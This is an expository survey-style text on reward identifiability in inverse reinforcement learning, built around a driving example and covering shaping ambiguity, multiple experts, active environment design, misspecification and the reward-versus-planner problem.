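In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim, Shiragur and colleagues found general conditions for identifying the reward when the expert is soft-optimal, the horizon is finite and the reward function is the same at every step. They distinguish two levels of identifiability. A task is weakly identifiable if the behaviour determines the total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant shared by trajectories with the same starting state. It is strongly identifiable if the behaviour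 determines the reward of every state-action pair, up to one constant shared by all pairs.

With deterministic dynamics and a single starting state, a task is always weakly identifiable. More reward makes a trajectory exponentially more likely, so with β = 1, one that is e times as likely as another must earn 1 more. To get from totals to individual rewards, the learner has to solve a system of linear equations. In the car example without discounting, compare three trips of three steps:

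- straight, straight, straight
- straight, straight, swerve
- straight, swerve, then one step in the ditch

The difference between the first two totals is the reward for swerving relative to keeping straight. The difference between the last two is the reward for a step in the ditch relative to a straight step on the road. These differences, together with the corresponding trip for the other action in the ditch, determine all the rewards up to a constant.

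For larger tasks, Kim and colleagues draw a graph whose points are state-action pairs, with an arrow from one pair to another if the second can directly follow the first. They prove that the task is strongly identifiable if, for some number T₀, every pair can be reached in exactly T₀ moves from a single starting pair, and the horizon is at least 2T₀. For the car, T₀ is 2, so the theorem guarantees strong identifiability for a horizon of 4, which means five decisions in their notation, although three are already enough.

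If every pair can eventually lead to every other, this kind of reachability is also necessary, and it is equivalent to the graph being aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles. A computer can check this in time proportional to the number of arrows. A ferry that is always at the north bank on even steps and at the south bank on odd steps fails the test. Adding c to every reward in the north and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the south does not change what the captain would do, because no decision affects which bank comes next.

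Such a graph is aperiodic if the agent can stay put in at least one state. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists to let a mouse stand still in a maze if they want to infer what it values there. This advice assumes that the mouse is soft-optimal, knows when the trial will end, and doesn't change what it values during the trial.

With random dynamics, even total rewards can be unidentifiable. If the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, a soft-optimal agent acts at random whether one state is worth 10 more than the others or all are worth the same. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random dynamics in which each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states. Actions are independent if no action's next-state probabilities are a weighted sum of the other actions' probabilities. Their result also allows any final reward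 that the learner knows in advance.

Both results need a reward that doesn't change as the deadline approaches. If the reward can change, the learner can again choose any value for each state, separately at each step before the end, and can no longer use the deadline to tell A from B. The learner also needs many recordings of the task from start to deadline, whereas in an endless task one sufficiently long recording can be enough.

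### Camera images and unreachable places

The proofs so far assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't cover states such as camera images or actions such as steering angles. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the theory in 2026 to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. They build on results by Cao and colleagues and on *Learning True Objectives*, in which Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues used linear algebra to characterise several kinds of identifiability in finite-horizon tasks.

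Their theorem covers a soft-optimal expert with a finite horizon, a fixed start distribution and rewards that may change from step to step. Two rewards produce the same distribution over trajectories if and only if they differ by a shaping term plus changes to the rewards of state-action pairs that occur with probability zero. For example, if no route from the start leads to a car park, the reward there could be a million or minus a million without changing the driver's behaviour.

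For a soft-optimal expert, these blind spots depend only on the start distribution and the dynamics. Such an expert gives every action positive probability, so changing its reward does not change which events have probability zero. The ditch is therefore not a blind spot for the driver who swerves on 10% of steps, though it is for a perfectly optimal driver, who never goes there. With finitely many recordings, a place that the expert can reach but almost never does is also a blind spot in practice.

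If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the theorem also gives a test for which changes in the weights leave behaviour unchanged. The test doesn't depend on the true weights, so a researcher who knows the features and the dynamics can find these changes before recording any demonstrations. For instance, if drivers can choose only between the coast and valley roads, nobody could learn the sum of the two weights from their choices.

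### Which ambiguities matter

Whether ambiguity in the reward does any harm depends on how the reward will be used. Joar Skalse and colleagues made this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if all the rewards that a given type of data cannot distinguish lead to the same result in that use.

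When rewards can depend on the next state as well as the current state and the action, there is a second ambiguity besides potential shaping. It is called S′-redistribution, and it moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action the same. This has no effect on planning under the original dynamics, but it can matter greatly under new dynamics, because changing the probabilities of the next states changes the averages. For instance, before the barrier existed, swerving never ended back on the road, so the reward for that outcome could have been anything.

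Applied to the two kinds of expert, and assuming that the whole policy and the dynamics are known, the test gives these answers:

| Intended use | Is an optimal expert's policy enough? | Is a soft-optimal expert's policy enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Find an optimal policy in the same environment | Yes, if the expert sometimes takes every optimal action | Yes |
| Rank all policies in the same environment | No | Yes |
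| Predict the effect of a known extra cost, with the same dynamics | No | Yes, if β is known |
| Predict behaviour under new dynamics | No | No |

The condition in the first row excludes rewards under which actions the expert never takes would be optimal, such as a reward of zero everywhere. The fine has the same effect under A, B and C for the reason given in the third row. Those rewards differ only by shaping, and they still do after we subtract the same fine from each.

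People use inferred rewards in both familiar and changed circumstances. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used a 360-million-parameter model to infer the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, and improved its measure of route quality by 16–24%. Rewards that differ only by shaping are interchangeable for recommending routes on much the same road network.

The survey also describes a forecast for Denmark, which has long had some of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. In 2022, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the existing taxes and simulated alternatives. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The direct cost of a tax resembles the fine in the driving example. But a tax reform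 can also change second-hand prices and a car's future value. When it does, the forecast depends on assumptions that cannot be tested using choices made under the old taxes.

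## What would narrow the reward down?

Recordings of an expert in one environment can't show which of the rewards that fit them is the true one. Adding recordings from a second environment sometimes identifies it, if the learner has the right model of how the expert chooses actions based on reward.

### Watching the driver on the altered road

In the driving example, reward A (a penalty for swerving) and reward B (a penalty for being in the ditch) fit the driving on the original road equally well. If we add a barrier that returns swerving cars to the road, A still predicts 90% straight driving, but B predicts 50%. So in 20 recorded steps on the altered road, we would expect about 18 straight steps under A and about 10 under B.

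The second recording also gives us the missing number. With β = 1, the log-odds of keeping straight on the original road are

log(0.9/0.1) = r(road, straight) − r(road, swerve) + 0.9 · [v(road) − v(ditch)]

where v is the expected future total that nobody observes. On the altered road, both actions lead back to the road, so the last term disappears and the log-odds equal the difference between the two rewards. Subtracting one equation from the other gives v(road) − v(ditch). This is 0 if the driver still keeps straight 90% of the time, and 2.44 if the share falls to 50%. Every reward then follows, up to a constant added everywhere.

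Cao and colleagues proved the general result for two soft-optimal experts who share a reward but face different dynamics or have different discount factors. The two environments must differ enough, because identification fails if one shaping term in the first and another in the second can produce the same new reward, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

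Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) showed how to check this condition by calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. We write I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, then stack the results for all actions. The two experts' behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For the car with and without the barrier, the rank is 3, as required. Rolland and colleagues also give a version for three or more experts.

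Observing drivers who differ in patience can narrow the reward down even if the road stays the same. A driver with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 would keep straight on 90% of steps under A but only 64% under B. Rolland and colleagues show that two experts with different known discount factors are enough to identify the reward in exactly those environments where one expert is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state.

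Some ambiguities remain no matter how many experts are observed. If the weather changes independently of what the driver does, adding 1 to every reward on rainy days changes no decision, so nobody could learn from the driving whether the driver enjoys rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that such outside variables always prevent full identification of the reward, even if they change differently in each environment. The ambiguity does no harm as long as the apprentice can't affect the weather either.

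### Environments that barely differ

Suppose the barrier has so many gaps that it catches only one swerving car in a hundred. The rank is still 3, so with unlimited data we could tell A from B. But the driver would keep straight in 89.9% of steps under B and 90% under A, and we would need roughly 300,000 steps to detect the difference.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the learner recovers the negative of the true reward. There are two states, and the expert prefers one. Actions have no effect in the first environment and a tiny effect in the second, so the expert acts almost at random in both, and the reversed reward fits its behavior nearly as well as the true one. The rank condition holds, but in a third environment, where actions matter, an apprentice with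 the reversed reward leaves the expert's preferred state whenever it can.

They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how close two sets of vectors come to overlapping. Here the sets are the shaping terms that behaviour can't reveal in each environment. If these sets nearly share a direction other than a constant, small errors in the estimated behaviour cause large errors in the reward. If the environments differ enough and the estimates are accurate enough, the learned reward leads to a nearly optimal policy under any dynamics. If the dynamics change only slightly, a single expert is enough.

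### Choosing what to change

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner design the environments in which the expert acts. They assume a perfectly optimal expert and a reward that depends only on the state. They set aside ambiguity that no experiment can resolve, such as in the reward's scale, and call it representational unidentifiability. Each new environment reduces the remaining ambiguity, which they call experimental unidentifiability.

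The earlier driver who never left the road did not show whether the grass verge was nearly as good as the road or as bad as the ditch. Amin and Singh's method would offer that driver a choice between staying on the verge for good and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the ditch with probability α and to the road otherwise. If the driver takes the gamble at α = 0.2 but refuses it at α = 0.3, the verge is worth between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale where the ditch is 0 and the road is 1. Each further gamble can halve this range.

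One environment can contain a separate gamble for every state, so the number of environments needed grows only as log(|S|/ε), where |S| is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough. Seven are used to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to place the others between them.

In practice, experimenters usually have to choose from a fixed list of environments. For this setting, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment that would exclude the most remaining rewards in the worst case. It needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan. They tested the approach on mazes of 10 × 10 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best learner that saw only one maze misjudged the reward of at least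 one square by more than 5.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends active choice to soft-optimal experts whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once its estimate is reliable, it picks the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. A learner choosing between A and B would pick the road with the barrier, since more demonstrations on the original road can't separate them.

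After n rounds, an apprentice that plans with the learned reward loses at most order 1/n, ignoring logarithms, in any available environment. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In theory, the first phase must gather an amount of information that grows with the fourth power of the horizon, but a much shorter first phase worked in the experiments, where the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally transferable reward. Outside the available environments, an error can remain that no demonstration within them would remove.

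### Assumptions about the form of the reward

If new environments aren't available, a learner can restrict the rewards it considers. Rolland and colleagues show that the fewer features a reward may depend on, the easier it is to identify. If the only feature is whether the car is in the ditch, only B fits the driver's behavior, up to a constant. If we add a feature for swerving on the road, A and C fit again. The driver's behavior is the same in both cases, so the choice of features alone excluded A and C.

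Rewards that may change at every step are even harder to identify. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It extends the current interval for as long as some constant reward explains the behaviour, then begins a new interval. They prove that the algorithm finds the fewest possible changes in polynomial time.

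The driver with reward B, for example, swerves more often as a deadline approaches. A reward equal to the logarithm of the action probabilities also fits this behaviour, but it changes at every step. The algorithm selects B because it stays constant. Shehab and colleagues also search for the smallest number of features that can explain the behaviour, which amounts to minimising the rank of a matrix. Minimising the rank exactly is hard, so they use a convex approximation.

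The learner can fix the reward of one action, called the anchor, in each state, as economists do. The values are then the only unknowns in the soft-optimal equation for that action, so the learner can solve for them and then compute the other rewards. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, but Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous".

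In the driving example, we could assume that holding the wheel straight earns 0 both on the road and in the ditch. The original behaviour then implies a reward of about −7.5 for swerving on the road, and a forecast of 99.9% straight driving beside the barrier. This reward fits the recordings as well as A and B do. Kang's description is therefore right for the original road, but a wrong anchor can make the forecast for a new road badly wrong. Anchors are more credible when something outside the data supports them. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction in which readers can stop at any time and earn nothing after they stop.

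Justin Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning in 2018 to learn the split between reward and shaping instead of assuming it. In one of their tests, a simulated four-legged figure lost the use of two legs. According to Rawat and Rust, a policy trained with GAIL failed completely, but the figure learned another gait using the reward from the new method. Kang shows that the split is reliable only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

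### Learning enough to plan well

An apprentice that knows which environment it will act in may not need to identify the reward fully. The rewards still under consideration only have to lead to the same policy there, and Rolland and colleagues give a condition for this when the apprentice has seen two experts in other environments. But if the apprentice must be ready for any dynamics, exact transfer requires identifying the reward up to a constant, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023.

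A learner can also estimate the whole feasible set and postpone the choice. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) credits Metelli and colleagues (2021) with defining this set explicitly and proving the first upper bound on the number of samples needed to estimate it. They also considered how well the resulting rewards transfer to an environment with different dynamics. A follow-up, *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), proved that any method needs on the order of

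H³|S||A|/ε² · (log(1/δ) + |S|)

samples in the worst case, where |A| is the number of actions, ε is the tolerated distance between the true and estimated sets, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Doubling the horizon H multiplies the requirement by eight. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), an algorithm called US-IRL matches this bound. But these samples only determine the boundaries of the feasible set more accurately. They don't remove any reward that truly fits the expert.

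Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore aim for a good apprentice rather than an accurate reward. Their method has to establish with confidence which action is better, but not by how much. The dynamics are known and fixed, and the learner chooses only the starting state of each demonstration. It starts with a prior probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities after every demonstration.

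Their method, PAC-EIG, works as follows:

1. For each state, find the action most likely to be optimal, and let the apprentice take it.
2. For each state and each alternative action, calculate the probability that the apprentice's choice is at least as good, that it is worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or that it is worse by more.
3. Request a demonstration from the starting state that should reveal the most about these three possibilities.
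4. Update the probabilities and repeat.

With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. If the apprentice's choice in every state loses less than 0.1, its total loss is below 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The goal is for this to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Bajgar and colleagues also bound the expected number of demonstrations needed, which they describe as the first such guarantee for active learning from an imperfect expert.

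An earlier method collected demonstrations wherever the expert's actions were hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues show that it can fail in a grid with a "jail" that the agent can't leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert picks at random, and the method keeps collecting demonstrations from the jail forever. The same would happen with our ditch, where the driver steers at random because steering has no effect. PAC-EIG avoids this because nothing the driver does in the ditch could improve the apprentice.

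The guarantee depends on the prior and on the model of the expert. Bajgar and colleagues assume that the expert is exponentially more likely to choose better actions, and that the learner knows how strongly the expert prefers them.

### What the driver believes

The barrier separates A from B only if the driver knows about it. A driver who has reward B but hasn't noticed the barrier still expects to land in the ditch after a swerve, and behaves as before:

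| True reward | Keeps straight if the driver knows about the barrier | Keeps straight if the driver doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 90% |
| C | 9% | 90% |

If the driver goes straight in 90% of steps, a learner that assumes the driver's beliefs are correct will infer reward A, whichever reward the driver has. More recordings will only make the learner more confident in A. A driver who goes straight out of habit would produce the same result. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that habitual plans and information the researcher can't see both violate the assumptions of the usual models of route choice.

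Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Without it, the expert's beliefs about the transition probabilities are also unknown. In a task with 10 states and two actions, there are 200 of these probabilities, while the expert's policy provides only 10 independent numbers.

Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), which assumed that a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, a simpler reward than anyone could assume for a commuter. With some limits on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

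### Which modelling errors matter

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a general analysis of the errors that arise when the expert follows one model of behaviour and the learner assumes another. Such an error is harmless for a given purpose if every reward the learner could infer is equivalent to the true one for that purpose.

A wrong value of β, the weight on the expert's entropy bonus, is harmless if the purpose is to rank policies. The inferred reward is β log π plus a shaping term, so a learner that assumes twice the true β infers twice the true reward, up to shaping, and the ranking stays the same. If the purpose is only to find an optimal policy, the common model in which better actions are exponentially more likely tolerates much larger errors, as long as the expert's most likely actions are the optimal ones. Errors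 in the discount factor or the dynamics are not harmless in general.

For example, suppose that reward B is true and the learner correctly assumes that the reward depends only on the state, but uses a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. It will infer that each step in the ditch is 2.79 worse than a step on the road, although the true difference is 0.83. It will still keep the car out of the ditch, but it will greatly overestimate how much the driver would give up to avoid it.

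In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate concluded that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Villin et al. and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give more reassuring results, in which an imperfect expert adds an error that depends on how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model. This distance isn't small for the driver who hasn't noticed the barrier. With reward B, keeping straight 90% of the time instead of 50% reduces the entropy bonus by 0.37 per step, or 3.7 over a discounted trip. These bounds are most useful for an expert who knows the environment well and rarely makes mistakes.

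### Preferences or irrationality?

It might seem that we could learn the model of the expert from behaviour too. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't provide it. They split the explanation of a policy into a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. Behaviour reveals only the result of combining the two. A driver who always keeps straight could be

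- rational, with a reward for keeping straight;
- perfectly irrational, always choosing the worst action, with a reward for swerving;
- indifferent, keeping straight by reflex whatever the reward.

New environments don't resolve this. If a planner and a reward explain what the driver does on every road, so does the opposite planner with the opposite reward. The barrier can help distinguish reward A from reward B, but it can't distinguish a driver who follows B from one who has the negative of B as a reward and does the reverse of what that reward recommends.

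Preferring the simplest explanation probably would not identify a person's real preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates the policy, so the policy's shortest description is at most slightly longer than the pair's. Adding a short instruction to ignore the reward turns a description of the policy into a description of the indifferent driver. The indifferent explanation is therefore at most a fixed amount longer than the simplest one, and the same is true of the other two. An explanation that separates a person's real preferences from their biases probably needs a longer program.

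The fixed length depends on the programming language, so simplicity could still exclude the odd explanations of a very simple agent. For something as complicated as a person, a few extra instructions make little difference. We could choose a language in which rational planners are short to describe, but that would assume the answer we are trying to infer.

A more practical approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known, then use it where the reward is unknown. Rohin Shah and colleagues explored this with simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). The approach requires the agent to make the same kinds of mistake in both sets of tasks. We could also ask people which of their actions were mistakes, but their answers are behaviour too, so we would have to assume that people are honest and can recognise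 their own mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that preferences can be inferred only with assumptions that go beyond the observed behaviour, and these replies all supply some. For apprenticeship learning, the assumption that rules out the perfectly irrational driver is modest, since people choose experts who visibly do the task well. Smaller apparent lapses are harder to interpret. If the driver's occasional swerves are mistakes, the apprentice should never swerve, but if they are responses to potholes that the recordings don't show, an apprentice that never swerves will hit the potholes.

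### Testing an inferred reward

New recordings from the original environment can't identify the true reward. Tran and colleagues conclude that researchers need either interventions or data from a process whose true reward they know. In their review of travel research, they found little evidence from actual interventions or from transfer between road networks.

Language models make the second kind of test possible, because researchers can train a model on a chosen reward and then try to recover it. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2025), Joselowitz and colleagues inferred rewards from models trained to avoid toxic text. The inferred rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy, but they also found that the rewards were not uniquely identifiable. Two rewards can agree on which of two texts is better in most cases and still favour different texts when a new model is trained to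 maximise them.
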